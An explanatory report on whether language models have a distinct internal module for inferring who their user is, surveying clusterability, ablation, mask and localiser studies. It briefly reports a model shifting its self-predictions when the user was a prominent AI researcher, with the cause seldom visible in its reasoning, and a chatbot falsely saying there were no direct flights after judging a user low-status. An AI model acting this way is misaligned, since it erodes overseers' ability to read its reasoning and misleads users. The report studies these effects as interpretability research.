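# Functional modularity in neural networks and whether a language model has a separate mechanism for modelling its user

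## What a user model is and what calling it a module would mean

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. While it answers someone, its internal state comes to carry information about that person, such as their likely age, level of expertise or purpose. Researchers call this information a *user model*. A system is functionally modular if it has separate parts for separate jobs. The question for this report is whether a separate part of the network builds the user model, or whether it comes from the same machinery that works out what the conversation is about.

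Suppose two people ask a chatbot, "Is it okay to lie if it makes someone happy?" One types only the question. The other first tells a story about a school friend whose drawing looked funny, and who smiled on hearing that it was the best ever. The first person might get a few paragraphs on white lies and trust. The second might get three short sentences about being kind and a suggestion to find something true to praise. The chatbot would have inferred that the second person was a child, though neither mentioned an age.

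For *The Age of Curiosity Meets the Age of AI*, Arif, Borah and Mihalcea (2026) wrote this pair of prompts and 499 others like it, and gave them to 13 models. Another language model scored the replies from 1 to 5 on how safe and suitable they were for a child aged 7 to 11. Childlike wording raised the average score by 0.887. Adding an instruction to the bare question that the user was a child of that age raised the score by 1.667.

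The *user inference* is the computation that leads from the words of the message about the drawing to something like "probably a child" and so produces the user model. The *task content* is everything in the conversation that bears on the answer apart from who the user is. Here that means a lie, a kind motive and a friend who is now pleased. The drawing is a clue to the writer's age, but it is also part of what the writer wants help with. A network with no user model might also answer a gentle story more gently, so the rise of 0.887 cannot show by itself that the models inferred that the user was a child. The added instruction avoids that problem but creates another, because it states the age and leaves nothing to infer.

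The same words can also lead to different inferences. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) gave six models an answer written by a 17-year-old male and had them choose among three labels for the writer: a male of 17, a female of 28 or a male of 45. Claude Fable 5 chose correctly in 33 of 36 trials. DeepSeek V4 chose correctly 4 times and picked the 28-year-old 25 times. Formal, hedged phrasing seems to have suggested an older writer. A user model is therefore whatever information about the user the network's internal state carries, right or wrong. *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) likewise studies who the model takes the user to be, whether or not that is correct.

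### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current chatbots run on transformers, a type of network that passes text through a stack of layers. For every token the network keeps a vector, a long list of numbers. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, the model that Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, examined, the list has 5,120 entries. Each layer contains an attention block and then an MLP block (short for multilayer perceptron), and each block adds its result to the vector. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write this as

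*r*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ + *m*ᵢ

where *r*ᵢ is the vector after layer *i*, *a*ᵢ is what attention adds, *m*ᵢ is what the MLP adds, and *r*₀ is the token's starting vector. This running sum is the *residual stream*. Layers have no private wires between them, so a later layer can use an earlier result only by picking it out of the sum.

An attention block consists of several *attention heads*. Each head copies information from some tokens to others. For example, a head could copy information from the word "school" to the final question mark many tokens later. The MLP block works on one token's vector at a time. It maps the vector to a larger set of hidden units, applies a nonlinear function to each, and converts the result back to a vector of the original length. Each hidden unit is a *neuron*. This report uses *component* to mean either a head or a whole MLP block, which are the large units of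 a transformer.

A network's *activations* are the numbers it computes for a particular input, and its *weights* are the connection strengths that training has fixed. A *feature* is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one property, for instance that a text is in French or that its writer is young. Features need not line up with neurons. A space of 5,120 dimensions has room for only 5,120 directions at right angles to one another, but for far more that are nearly at right angles, so a network can store more features than it has dimensions. This is called *superposition*, and it makes features overlap, so that reading one picks up a little of others. To separate them, researchers often train a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that rewrites the activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. They hope that each nonzero number stands for a single feature.

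A *circuit* is a small set of units, with the connections between them, that accounts for a behaviour on a given task. Arora and colleagues looked for a circuit for subject-verb agreement, the choice of "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They tested candidates by *ablation*, which removes a unit's contribution by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to its value on some other input. Using zero is simplest, but it can push the network into a state that ordinary text never produces. The behaviour should survive when everything outside a good circuit is ablated, and disappear when the circuit itself is ablated. In Llama 3.1 8B, about 200 neurons passed both tests almost perfectly.

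Two further tools work with information in the activations, regardless of where in the network it arose. A *probe* is a small classifier that learns to predict a property from activations. The probes of Chen and colleagues multiply each entry of the residual stream by a learned weight, add up the products and turn the total into a probability, such as the probability that the user is under 13. *Steering* changes what the model does by adding a vector to the activations, so that *x* becomes *x* + *Nv*, where *v* is a direction such as "younger user" and *N* sets the strength. Successful steering shows that a change along that direction affects the output. A probe can't show this, because it can succeed on information that the network never uses.

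### Where the idea of a module comes from

Herbert Simon gave modularity a quantitative form in a 1962 paper. Levin's *The Architect of Complexity* credits that paper with interweaving complexity, hierarchy, modularity and near-decomposability. Simon's example of near-decomposability is a building whose outer walls let no heat through. The walls between rooms let a little through, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after some hours the cubicles within a room are at the same temperature, but the rooms still differ. After some days the whole building is at nearly one temperature.

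A table can list the rate of heat flow between every pair of cubicles, with the cubicles of each room side by side. The large numbers then fall into square blocks along the diagonal, and every number outside the blocks is smaller than some chosen threshold, ε. A system with such a table is *nearly decomposable*. Each room behaves almost as if the others did not exist in the short run, and in the long run it depends on them only in aggregate, so an observer needs only one thermometer per room. Modularity here is a matter of degree, since fewer systems qualify under a stricter ε. Simon had to loosen the definition slightly to include economies, where consumption has strong links to most industries. The residual stream raises a similar difficulty, because every head and MLP block reads from it and writes to it.

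The philosopher Jerry Fodor applied the idea to minds in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009) sets out his nine marks of a module:

- it handles a restricted subject matter;
- it runs whether or not its owner wants it to;
- it keeps its intermediate steps from the rest of the mind;
- it works fast;
- it draws on no information from outside itself and its inputs;
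- its outputs are fairly simple;
- it occupies fixed neural circuitry;
- it breaks down in characteristic ways;
- it develops on a characteristic schedule.

Fodor counted a system as a module if it had most of the nine features "to some interesting extent". He considered *informational encapsulation*, a restriction on using information from outside the system, the most important. Visual illusions are the standard example. Two equal lines with arrowheads pointing opposite ways still look unequal to someone who has just measured them, because knowing their lengths does not change how they look.

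User inference would do badly on that test. Fodor himself held that perception and language are modular but that forming beliefs is not, because anything a person knows may bear on what to believe next. Inferring who a user is seems much more like forming a belief. A spelling mistake, a mention of homework or a question about pensions may all be evidence, and attention heads can draw on any earlier token. Characteristic breakdown is a more promising mark of modularity. Some people with brain damage lose the ability to recognise faces but are otherwise cognitively normal, which suggests that face recognition has its own machinery. Researchers can run a deliberate version of this experiment on a language model by ablating parts of it.

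Later writers dropped most of the list. In *Modularity in Cognition* (2006), Barrett and Kurzban complained that critics kept treating the absence of one feature as a refutation. They pointed out that biologists regard the liver, the skin and hair follicles as specialised structures even though no single checklist covers all three. Following Steven Pinker, they defined a module by the operations it performs on the information it receives, regardless of its location, which may differ between brains.

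This functional reading may be too broad. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if modules can draw on outside information, modularity does less to explain why damage can remove one ability and spare the others. Also, any language model that adapts its answers to children performs user inference in some way, so if the job alone made a module, every such model would have one regardless of its internal structure. A more workable definition is that a *module* is a part of a system that does one job and that someone can identify, change or remove largely independently of the rest.

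### Four views of what would count

There are four views of what "part" means here. On the weights view, a module is a group of units with strong connections to each other and weak ones to everything else. Researchers can look for it in the weights before giving the model any conversations. On the ablation view, which comes from the study of brain damage, a module is the set of parts that one ability needs and other abilities do not. Removing a module for user inference should leave the model unable to tell children from adults but still able to translate and do sums. On the state view, user inference is modular if the activations contain a state that represents the user and that someone can read and change on its own, even if the computation behind it is spread across the network. The fourth view is that user inference is ordinary reading comprehension and has no mechanism of its own, because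 the heads and features that do it also serve many other tasks. Some neuroscientists make a similar argument about single brain regions.

### What turns on the answer

People want to inspect user models, and asking the chatbot is a poor way to do it. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues kept the tasks the same but varied the user's identity across 280 people, some of them famous. When the user was a well-known figure in AI, Claude Sonnet 5 gave lower estimates of the chance that it would act as it had just said it would. The effects were modest, with an average drop of 1.4 percentage points and a drop of 5.0 for one researcher. But a judge model found that the reasoning explicitly mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of the 14,066 trials in the main run, so someone who reads only the reasoning will usually miss the cause. If the model has a distinct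 internal state for the user, a single instrument could display it. Otherwise, a probe for age measures only age, and its designers have to think of every other attribute themselves.

Chen and colleagues built a dashboard that shows a chatbot's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and lets the user overrule them. Users might want to do this because a wrong estimate can lead the chatbot to give false information. In one test, the chatbot was asked about travel to Hawaii and offered both direct and connecting flights, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it said there were no direct flights. Holmov and colleagues found that changing a model's estimate of the user's intent changes how often it refuses harmful requests.

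It is less certain whether anyone can make such a correction cleanly. When Holmov and colleagues steered one attribute of the user in Llama-3.1-8B, the model's answers about that attribute flipped 78% of the time, and its answers about the twelve other attributes flipped 37% of the time on average. Some of the changes to other attributes may be reasonable, since education and income are correlated and a model that revised one might be right to revise the other. These figures also don't measure damage to the task content, which would require testing whether the steered model still understands the question as well as before.

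Of the things one might do with a module, removing it requires the most separation from the rest of the model. Suppose a company doesn't want its chatbot to guess users' ages and looks for the parts to delete. A user then asks for birthday present ideas for a niece who is turning seven. The model now has to represent a child who is not the user. If the same features represent "child" in both cases, deleting them will stop the guessing but also make the advice about the present worse.

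## Modules as tightly connected groups of weights

The company in that example would first have to find the parts of the network that estimate users' ages. It could write conversations with children and adults and check which parts respond differently, but, as with a probe, it would find only what it thought to look for. A chatbot might also have a group of neurons that tracks how impatient the user is, or some blend of age, mood and purpose that English has no word for, and nobody would write the conversations needed to find that group.

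The weights view avoids this problem by looking for groups of strongly connected neurons. *Clusterability in Neural Networks* (Filan, Casper and colleagues, 2021) defines a network's *clusterability* as the degree to which it divides into such groups. This definition doesn't refer to training data, activations or outputs, so the groups don't depend on anyone's choice of task.

### How to measure clusterability

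Filan and colleagues first turn the network into a graph in which each neuron is a node. Two neurons in adjacent layers get a link whose strength is the absolute value of the weight between them, so an inhibiting connection counts the same as an equally strong exciting one. In a convolutional network (CNN), which slides small filters over an image, each filter's output counts as one neuron.

They then need a score for any proposed division into groups. The *volume* of a group *X*, vol(*X*), is the total strength of the links at each of its neurons, added up over the neurons. *W*(*X*, rest) is the total strength of the links that leave the group. For a division into *k* groups, the *normalised cut*, or n-cut, is

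n-cut = Σᵢ *W*(*X*ᵢ, rest) / vol(*X*ᵢ)

A low n-cut means that little of each group's connection strength leaves the group. Dividing by volume prevents a division from scoring well just by splitting off one weakly connected neuron. All of a lone neuron's links leave its group, so it adds 1 to the sum, the most any group can add.

A small example network has neurons a1 and a2 in one layer and b1 and b2 in the next. The links a1–b1 and a2–b2 have strength 1, and the cross links a1–b2 and a2–b1 have strength 0.1. The strengths of each neuron's links add up to 1.1, so any pair of neurons has a volume of 2.2. The natural split puts a1 with b1 and a2 with b2. Only the two cross links run between these groups, so the n-cut is 2 × 0.2/2.2 = 0.18. If a1 is grouped with b2 and a2 with b1, both strong links run between the groups and the n-cut is 2 × 2/2.2 = 1.82. Splitting the network by layer is worse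 still, with an n-cut of 2, because every link runs between the groups.

If you pick one of the *k* groups at random, then pick a link end in it with probability proportional to the link's strength, the chance that the link leaves the group is the n-cut divided by *k*. For the natural split above, this chance is 9%.

Real networks have too many possible divisions to try them all, so Filan and colleagues use an approximation called *spectral clustering*. *A* is the table of link strengths between all pairs of neurons, and *D* is a table with each neuron's total link strength on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The method finds the eigenvectors of *D*⁻¹(*D* − *A*) with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector gives every neuron a number, and strongly linked neurons tend to get similar numbers. In the four-neuron example, the smallest eigenvalue is 0, and its eigenvector gives all four neurons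 the same number, so it doesn't divide them. The next eigenvalue is 0.18, and its eigenvector gives +1 to a1 and b1 and −1 to a2 and b2, which is the natural split. For larger networks, the method uses *k* eigenvectors as coordinates and sorts the neurons into *k* groups of near neighbours. Filan and colleagues mostly used *k* = 12.

A low n-cut is not enough by itself. Any network with a few large weights and many small ones will have some division that looks good. Filan and colleagues therefore shuffle the weights within each layer at random, cluster the shuffled network, and repeat this 50 times. A trained network is *relatively* clusterable if its n-cut is lower than those of its shuffles. The comparison needs a network of some size. Two 1s and two 0.1s can be arranged in only six ways in the example, and two of the six give an n-cut of 0.18, so a third of the shuffles would match the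 original by luck. (The other four get no lower than 1.05.)

### Results in image classifiers

These measurements date from 2021 and cover only image classifiers. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs, and ImageNet contains larger ones. Some networks were trained with *dropout*, which switches off random neurons at each training step. Some were trained with *pruning*, which sets the smallest weights to zero, in this case until 90% of the weights had been removed.

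| Network and training | n-cut | Average n-cut of its shuffles | Networks that beat all their shuffles |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP on MNIST, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| MLP on MNIST, dropout, pruned | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| Small CNN on MNIST, pruned | 10.46 | 10.03 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG (a deeper CNN) on CIFAR-10, pruned | 8.13 | 3.60 | 0 of 5 |
| VGG on CIFAR-10, dropout, pruned | 6.34 | 7.98 | 5 of 5 |
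| VGG-16 on ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 1 of 1 |

MLPs were reliably clusterable except when training penalised large weights, which had erratic effects on clusterability. Small CNNs were mostly not clusterable. Each of the six ImageNet networks that Filan and colleagues tested had a lower n-cut than at least 99 of 100 copies with shuffled weights.

The structure seems to come from learning. MLPs trained on random images with random labels learned nothing, and after pruning they were no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the random set was small enough to memorise, all ten networks trained without dropout memorised it, and all ten were more clusterable than every shuffle. The kind of task also mattered. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in one image and asked for the last digit of their sum, a task in which one part of the network could process the left half while another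 processed the right. All five pruned networks were more clusterable than their shuffles, compared with three of five when both halves showed the same digit and the network only had to name it.

However, the groups are far from separate. An n-cut of 8.35 with 12 groups means that about 70% of a typical group's connection strength leaves the group, compared with 77% after shuffling. That is too much for the network to be nearly decomposable in Simon's sense. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), an earlier version of the work that used four groups, describes trained networks as "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense".

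### Whether the groups do distinct jobs

A group of neurons with strong internal links might still have no particular function. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) divided each cluster by layer, ablated each piece, and compared the loss in accuracy with the loss from ablating random sets of the same number of neurons in the same layer. Unusually many of the pieces were very important, even when the clustering used only weights, but many others were unimportant. The typical piece mattered more than a random set in VGG-16 on ImageNet, but less in the VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

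A piece can be important without having its own function, so Hod and colleagues tested for function in two ways. If a piece were responsible for recognising cats, ablating it should reduce accuracy on cats more than on other classes. They found almost no sign of this, and the damage was often spread more evenly over the classes than when they ablated random sets of neurons. They also generated an image to excite all the neurons in a piece as strongly as possible. In most of the networks, a single image could excite a real piece more than a random set, which suggests that the neurons in a piece respond to related things in the input.

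By analogy, a cluster in a language model might respond to misspellings and short sentences without being where the model infers that the writer is a child. Such a cluster would not serve user inference alone, because misspellings also matter for working out which word the writer meant. Clustering also doesn't identify what each group does. To learn that a cluster tracks impatience, someone would have to think of testing it with impatient users, so the weights view loses its main advantage once researchers want to know the groups' functions.

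It is also unclear which neurons should count as doing the same job. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, trained several hundred small MLPs on MNIST and grouped the neurons by what they did instead of by their weights. They counted two neurons as similar either if they responded to the same inputs (upstream measures) or if changing them had similar effects on the output (downstream measures). Measures of the same type mostly gave similar groupings, but there was little agreement between the two types. In a chatbot, the neurons that respond to signs of a young writer could be a different group from the neurons that make the answer simpler, and only the first group would be doing user inference.

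Lange and colleagues found that dropout greatly raised their modularity scores, apparently because it turned neurons into near-copies of one another, so that a copy could fill in when a neuron was switched off. They suggest that this may also be why dropout made the weights more clusterable in Filan and colleagues' experiments. If so, some of the best results in the table reflect redundant neurons rather than a division of labour.

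Training on a modular task does not reliably produce modules in the weights. In *Neural Sculpting*, Patil, Michael and Dovrolis (2023) trained small networks on logic functions whose structure they knew in advance. One function had two independent halves, so two outputs depended only on the first two inputs and two depended only on the other inputs. For each input-output pair, they multiplied the absolute weights along every path connecting the two and added up the products. If a network kept the halves separate, these totals should be much smaller between halves than within them. This was true of the three networks with one hidden layer but not of the six deeper ones, although all nine had learned the function perfectly. In the deeper networks, the paths between halves presumably cancelled out or never became active. Their halves separated only after Patil and colleagues repeatedly pruned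 connections and retrained.

Their second function computed some intermediate results once and used them for many outputs. Hidden layers of three and two neurons were enough to learn it, but wider networks used nearly all their neurons. Pruning connections usually reduced the second layer to two neurons but did not reduce the first to three. To achieve that, Patil and colleagues had to prune whole neurons before pruning connections. The modularity score they used to choose the number of groups in a layer also failed when all the neurons belonged to one group or each formed its own, so they had to add a separate test for these cases.

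Reuse creates a more basic difficulty for the normalised cut. Suppose a group of neurons has internal links with a total strength of 5 and sends its result to one other place through a link of strength 1. The volume counts each internal link twice, once at each end, so the group adds 1/11 = 0.09 to the n-cut. If the group sends its result to ten places through ten such links, it adds 10/20 = 0.5. It then looks over five times less modular, even though it does the same job just as independently. A user model would have the same problem. An estimate that the user is a child is useful because it can affect the answer's vocabulary, length and examples, and whether to give an answer at all. The more the network uses the estimate, the less the neurons that produce it will look like a module.

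### How separate the wiring has to be

In *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, Béna and Goodman (2021) built groups into a network, whereas the studies so far looked for groups in trained networks. Their network had two halves of 100 neurons, each with dense internal connections, and each half received its own handwritten digit. The task was to name one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. In the tidiest solution, each half recognises its own digit and sends the other half only a single bit, indicating whether that digit is odd or even.

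The experimenters varied *p*, the fraction of possible connections between the halves that actually existed. A standard score for structural modularity, *Q*, compares the share of connections inside groups with the share expected by chance. For this network

*Q* = (1 − *p*) / 2(1 + *p*)

which runs from 0, when every neuron connects to every other, to almost 0.5, when there is hardly any link between the halves. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways. They retrained a narrow output from each half to see which digit it could report, they compared a half's activity across inputs that shared one digit, and they used weight masks, which pick out the weights that suffice for a subtask. The first two measures only started to rise when *Q* passed 0.49. At that point fewer than 1% of the possible connections between the halves remained, or 100 out of 10,000 in each direction. The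 masks showed a more gradual rise, but not much of one until *Q* reached about 0.4. A network with *Q* = 0.35, which sounds quite modular on a scale that ends at 0.5, could have almost no specialisation at all.

In *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, Béna and Goodman (2025) found that specialisation also depends on resources and inputs. They used smaller networks, typically with 25 neurons per half. Specialisation was stronger when the halves were small and had few connections between them. When both halves saw both digits, specialisation was much weaker and size became the deciding factor, with each half beginning to specialise when it was too small to recognise two digits by itself. The halves did not specialise if the two digits were strongly correlated. Specialisation also changed while the network ran, and when there were many connections between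 the halves, it collapsed as soon as they began to communicate.

Hardly any of these conditions hold for user inference in a chatbot. The same words carry the clues about the user and the content of the task. The two are also correlated, since a question about long division is itself evidence of the writer's age. Every block reads from and writes to one residual stream, and a large model is unlikely to be so short of neurons that it has to divide up the work. On this evidence, ordinary training seems unlikely to produce a separately wired user module. The evidence comes from toy networks, though, and it concerns whether separate wiring leads to separate jobs. Jobs could also separate without separate wiring, and Béna and Goodman cite studies in which specialised functions emerged in networks with no modular structure.

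### Training a network to keep jobs apart

Filan and colleagues tested whether training could produce modules by adding a penalty for low clusterability. The matrix used for spectral clustering has *k* eigenvalues equal to zero when a network consists of *k* disconnected pieces, so pushing the second, third and fourth smallest eigenvalues towards zero should separate the network into four groups. In small MLPs trained on shrunken MNIST digits and then pruned, the penalty lowered the average n-cut from 7.11 to 5.51, and test accuracy fell from 93.4% to 89.6%. Without pruning, the penalty didn't reduce accuracy, but most of the networks were no more clusterable than versions with their weights shuffled.

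Filan and colleagues got better results with a method that needs less computation. Before training, they randomly gave each hidden neuron one of ten tags, then strengthened the links between neurons with the same tag and weakened the rest. Pruned MLPs trained this way on MNIST had an n-cut of 5.75, against 9.20 with their weights shuffled, and lost no accuracy. The method had little effect on CNNs. Because the tags were random, it also gave no control over which function each group would learn.

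The training method in *CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) assigns a job to each module, and it works on language models of up to 32 billion parameters. It divides the weights into blocks, such as the weights of one attention head or of a set of MLP neurons, and learns how far each block belongs to a shared module or to one of six specialised ones. Each training text is labelled with its domain, such as code, law or biomedicine. For each block, the method compares the changes that texts from different domains would make to the weights. If the changes go in the same direction, the method shifts the block towards the shared module. If one domain would make a large change in a different direction, the method shifts the block towards that domain's module, and the block then learns mainly from that domain's texts.

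Meng and colleagues then removed the modules one at a time. In Qwen3-8B, removing a module raised the model's prediction error by an average of 0.156 on the module's own domain and 0.011 on the others. When they assigned the blocks at random and trained the model in the same way, the increases were 0.037 and 0.011. The learned modules were more specialised in Qwen3-32B, where the increases were 0.166 and 0.006. The separation doesn't seem to have reduced the models' ability much, since they scored higher on average than the best competing method in nine of twelve comparisons on standard tests. A 160-million-parameter model trained without a shared module made worse predictions, and its specialised modules were less specialised.

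None of this required sparse wiring. CORTEX does not reward strong links within a module or weak links between modules, so its modules meet the ablation standard but might well have a high n-cut. It also loses the main advantage of the weights view, because someone has to choose the domains and label the texts.

The domains in CORTEX are subject areas, and replacing them with kinds of user would not produce a module for user inference. If the labels were "child" and "adult", the method would tend to create one module for answering children and another for answering adults. Removing the child module should make answers to children worse, but the model might still recognise that a user is a child. To separate out the inference, the training would have to treat working out who the user is as a separate task with its own examples. Béna and Goodman's results suggest keeping such a module small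 and giving it few connections to the rest of the network.

Even then, the rest of the network would receive the same conversation and could infer the user's age separately. In the two-digit experiments, giving each half its own input largely prevented this duplication. A chatbot's designers can't do the same, because the part that produces the reply needs the user's words.

### Different weights for the same network

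The most serious objection to the weights view is that networks with very different weights can compute the same function. Many MLPs use the ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into zero. For any positive number *c*, ReLU(*cz*) = *c* · ReLU(*z*). Multiplying a neuron's incoming weights and bias by *c* and dividing its outgoing weights by *c* therefore leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

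Rescaling does change the graph. In a chain of four neurons, x–h–y–z, where every link has strength 1, a split in the middle cuts one link and leaves each half with a volume of 3, so the n-cut is 1/3 + 1/3, or about 0.67. Rescaling h with *c* = 10 raises the strength of x–h to 10, lowers h–y to 0.1, and leaves y–z at 1. The same split now has an n-cut of 0.1/20.1 + 0.1/2.1, or about 0.05. By this measure the chain is now more modular than the four-neuron example with two nearly separate pairs, although it is still a single chain and computes what it did before.

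Filan and colleagues point out this problem. A penalty for low clusterability would reward a network for such rescaling, which in their words would not make it "more modular in any real sense". They therefore rescale every hidden neuron after each training step so that the vector of its incoming weights and bias has a length of √2. Each neuron then has only one permitted scale, so the network can't reduce the penalty by rescaling. The rule is still a convention, and another rule, such as equal lengths for incoming and outgoing weights, would give a different graph and perhaps different groups. There is some reason to prefer equal lengths, because a penalty on squared weights, which is common in training, is smallest when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights balance in this way, so training tends to produce that scale. The comparison with shuffled weights doesn't answer the objection,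 because shuffling destroys patterns that come from the scale of individual neurons along with any real grouping.

In transformers, the weights can be changed in a second way without affecting the computation. Blocks communicate only through the residual stream, and the computation doesn't depend on which directions in that space serve as coordinates. Let *R* be a rotation. Suppose every block writes *Ra* instead of *a*, so that the stream carries *Rr* instead of *r*, and every set of reading weights *w* becomes *Rw*. A neuron that used to receive *w* · *r* now receives *Rw* · *Rr*, which is the same number because rotating two vectors together doesn't change their dot product. Most current models also rescale the stream by its length before each block reads it, but a rotation doesn't change the length, so the result is essentially the same.

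A graph with the stream's coordinates as nodes would look quite different after a rotation. In two dimensions, a neuron with reading weights (1, 0) has one strong link. After a rotation by 45 degrees, its weights are (0.71, 0.71) and it has two links of equal strength. With 5,120 dimensions, a rotation can spread a single link over thousands of coordinates, or concentrate thousands of links into one. A score based on the stream's coordinates may therefore measure the choice of coordinates and not anything the network does. But an argument from symmetry can't settle what training will produce. Lange and colleagues found that a penalty on squared weights raised the modularity scores of their networks, which had no residual stream. They had predicted almost no effect, because rotation leaves the penalty unchanged while modularity "depends on axis-alignment".

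The graph could avoid this problem by leaving out the coordinates. The link between two neurons in different layers could be the dot product of the vector that the earlier one writes and the vector that the later one reads, which no rotation can change. It would still depend on the scale of each neuron, so the rule for rescaling would have to stay. But this links every neuron to every neuron in all later layers. Llama 3.1 8B has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so it would have roughly 100 billion links. The graph would also leave out attention. A neuron that responds to the word "school" early in a conversation can directly affect a neuron that shapes the answer many tokens later only if some attention head copies information between those positions, and whether one does depends on the text. User inference relies heavily on clues from earlier in the conversation, so many of the links that matter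 most for it have no fixed strength in the weights.

None of these studies looked for user inference. Filan and colleagues and Hod and colleagues worked with image classifiers, Lange and colleagues and Béna and Goodman with small networks for recognising handwritten characters, and Patil and colleagues with logic functions and digits. To search a chatbot, researchers would have to choose a scale for every neuron, find a way to include attention, cluster the graph and compare the result with shuffled weights. If that comparison supported some of the groups, they would still have to ablate each one and test whether the model could still tell a child from an adult.

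## Modules as parts that only one ability needs

Researchers can also ablate parts of a network without clustering it first. On the ablation view, a module is any set of units whose removal damages one ability and spares the others, wherever the units lie and however they connect. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) compares its experiments with cases in which damage to the brain's left-hemisphere language regions severely impairs language but leaves formal reasoning intact.

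If ablating some neurons makes a chatbot worse at guessing ages but not at adding numbers, that is weak evidence of a module, because guessing ages may be the more fragile ability, which any damage would affect first. The evidence is much stronger if ablating a second set of neurons impairs addition but not guessing ages. Neurologists call this pair of results a *double dissociation*, and a difference in fragility can't explain both.

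It may be hard to remove a language model's understanding of a question without also removing its ability to infer things about the user. A model that no longer understood a question about homework would probably also miss what the question reveals about the writer. A more realistic test is to remove user inference and check whether the model still understands the question.

### Learning which weights a task needs

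An early version of the test worked on individual weights. Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, argued that neurons are too coarse a unit, because two jobs can pass through the same neuron and still use different weights. Their method has four steps:

1. Train a network on everything it has to do, then freeze its weights.
2. Give each weight a probability of being kept, starting at 0.9. Train these probabilities on task A alone, with a penalty that pushes them down, so that a weight tends to survive only if task A needs it. Then round each probability to "keep" or "remove". The result is a *mask*.
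3. Apply the mask and test the network on tasks A and B. If it can do only A, the mask has isolated weights that are enough for A but not for B.
4. Invert the mask, which removes the weights that A needed and restores the others. If the network now fails at A but can still do B, those weights mattered only for A.

Choosing which weights to keep is a kind of training, so step 2 could assemble a subnetwork that the original network never used as a unit. Step 4 partly guards against this by testing whether the network still works without those weights. But the result is clear only when the two tasks share no weights, because inverting the mask also removes any shared ones.

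Csordás and colleagues looked for two properties. A network *specialises* if it uses different modules for very different functions, and it *reuses* a module if it applies the same one whenever a function recurs. To test for specialisation, they trained an ordinary feedforward network and an LSTM, a network that works in steps and carries a memory from one to the next, to add or multiply two numbers. An extra input specified the operation. In both networks, the operations shared more weights in the first and last layers than in between, which suggests some specialisation. When the researchers kept only the weights for one operation, the feedforward network tended to perform that operation whichever one the input specified. The LSTM tended to produce invalid answers, so its two operations were probably more entangled.

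Csordás and colleagues tested for reuse by having networks compute *a* + *b* and *c* + *d*, with separate inputs and outputs for each sum. The networks learned two adders, although one would have been enough. When the researchers removed the weights for the first sum, the feedforward network got only 20% of first sums right but still 94% of second sums. The LSTM got 2% of first sums and 100% of second sums right.

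They also tested a transformer and an LSTM on SCAN, a task that turns commands such as "jump twice" into a series of moves. Masks trained on some combinations of commands removed weights that other combinations needed, even though the same rules applied to both. Image classifiers had weights that mattered for only one class. Without the weights for aeroplanes, a network mistook aeroplanes for birds and ships, which also tend to appear against blue backgrounds. Hod and colleagues had found almost no class-specific damage when they ablated clusters of neurons, perhaps because they did not search for each class separately.

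Reuse matters for user inference too. Suppose a model uses one set of weights to infer that a writer is young from misspellings, and another to infer it from mentions of homework. If either set were removed, the model could still use the other clue. Ablation would then seem to show that user inference has no module, even though both sets are used only for user inference. Csordás and colleagues found that whether two tasks shared weights depended more on whether they had the same inputs and outputs than on whether they required the same operation. A transformer applies the same weights to every token, which should encourage reuse, but the SCAN results show that this doesn't guarantee reuse.

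### Borrowing a method from brain imaging

Neuroscientists find specialised brain regions with a *localiser*, a pair of closely matched tasks, only one of which needs the ability being studied. For theory of mind, the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states, they often compare stories about false beliefs with stories about outdated photographs. One story might be about a man who doesn't know that someone has moved his keys, and the other about a photograph of something that has since changed. Both involve outdated information, but only the first involves a mind, so a region that responds more to the first may play a role in theory of mind.

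In *The LLM Language Network* (2025), AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues applied the method to 18 language models. They identified the units that best distinguished sentences from lists of non-words. Ablating these units harmed performance on language tasks more than ablating the same number of other units. EPFL, where most of them worked, announced in *New preprint* (2025) that the study had also found units mirroring the brain's networks for theory of mind and for demanding reasoning.

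The evidence for those two networks was weaker. Han and colleagues describe the study's results for reasoning as mixed, and a larger follow-up, which included two of the original researchers, failed to find a causal role for the units. That follow-up, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), used one localiser that compared ten false-belief stories with ten false-photograph stories, and another that compared hard sums with easy ones. In 11 language models and 5 models that also take images, ablating the 1% of units that each localiser ranked highest did no significantly greater harm than ablating random units. On a set of mathematics problems, ablating the lowest-ranked units did more harm than ablating the highest-ranked. On all three theory-of-mind tests, ablating the mathematics units did more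 harm than ablating the theory-of-mind units.

The method has several weaknesses that could explain this. It selects units that respond differently to the two kinds of story, whether or not the answer depends on them. It also always selects a top 1%, even if no unit is special, and with only twenty stories much of that 1% could be noise. Finally, the units were coordinates of the residual stream, the vector that each layer passes on, and not neurons. Those coordinates are partly arbitrary, as explained in the argument about rotation. The choice of units can't be the whole explanation, though, because the same kind of unit had worked for language.

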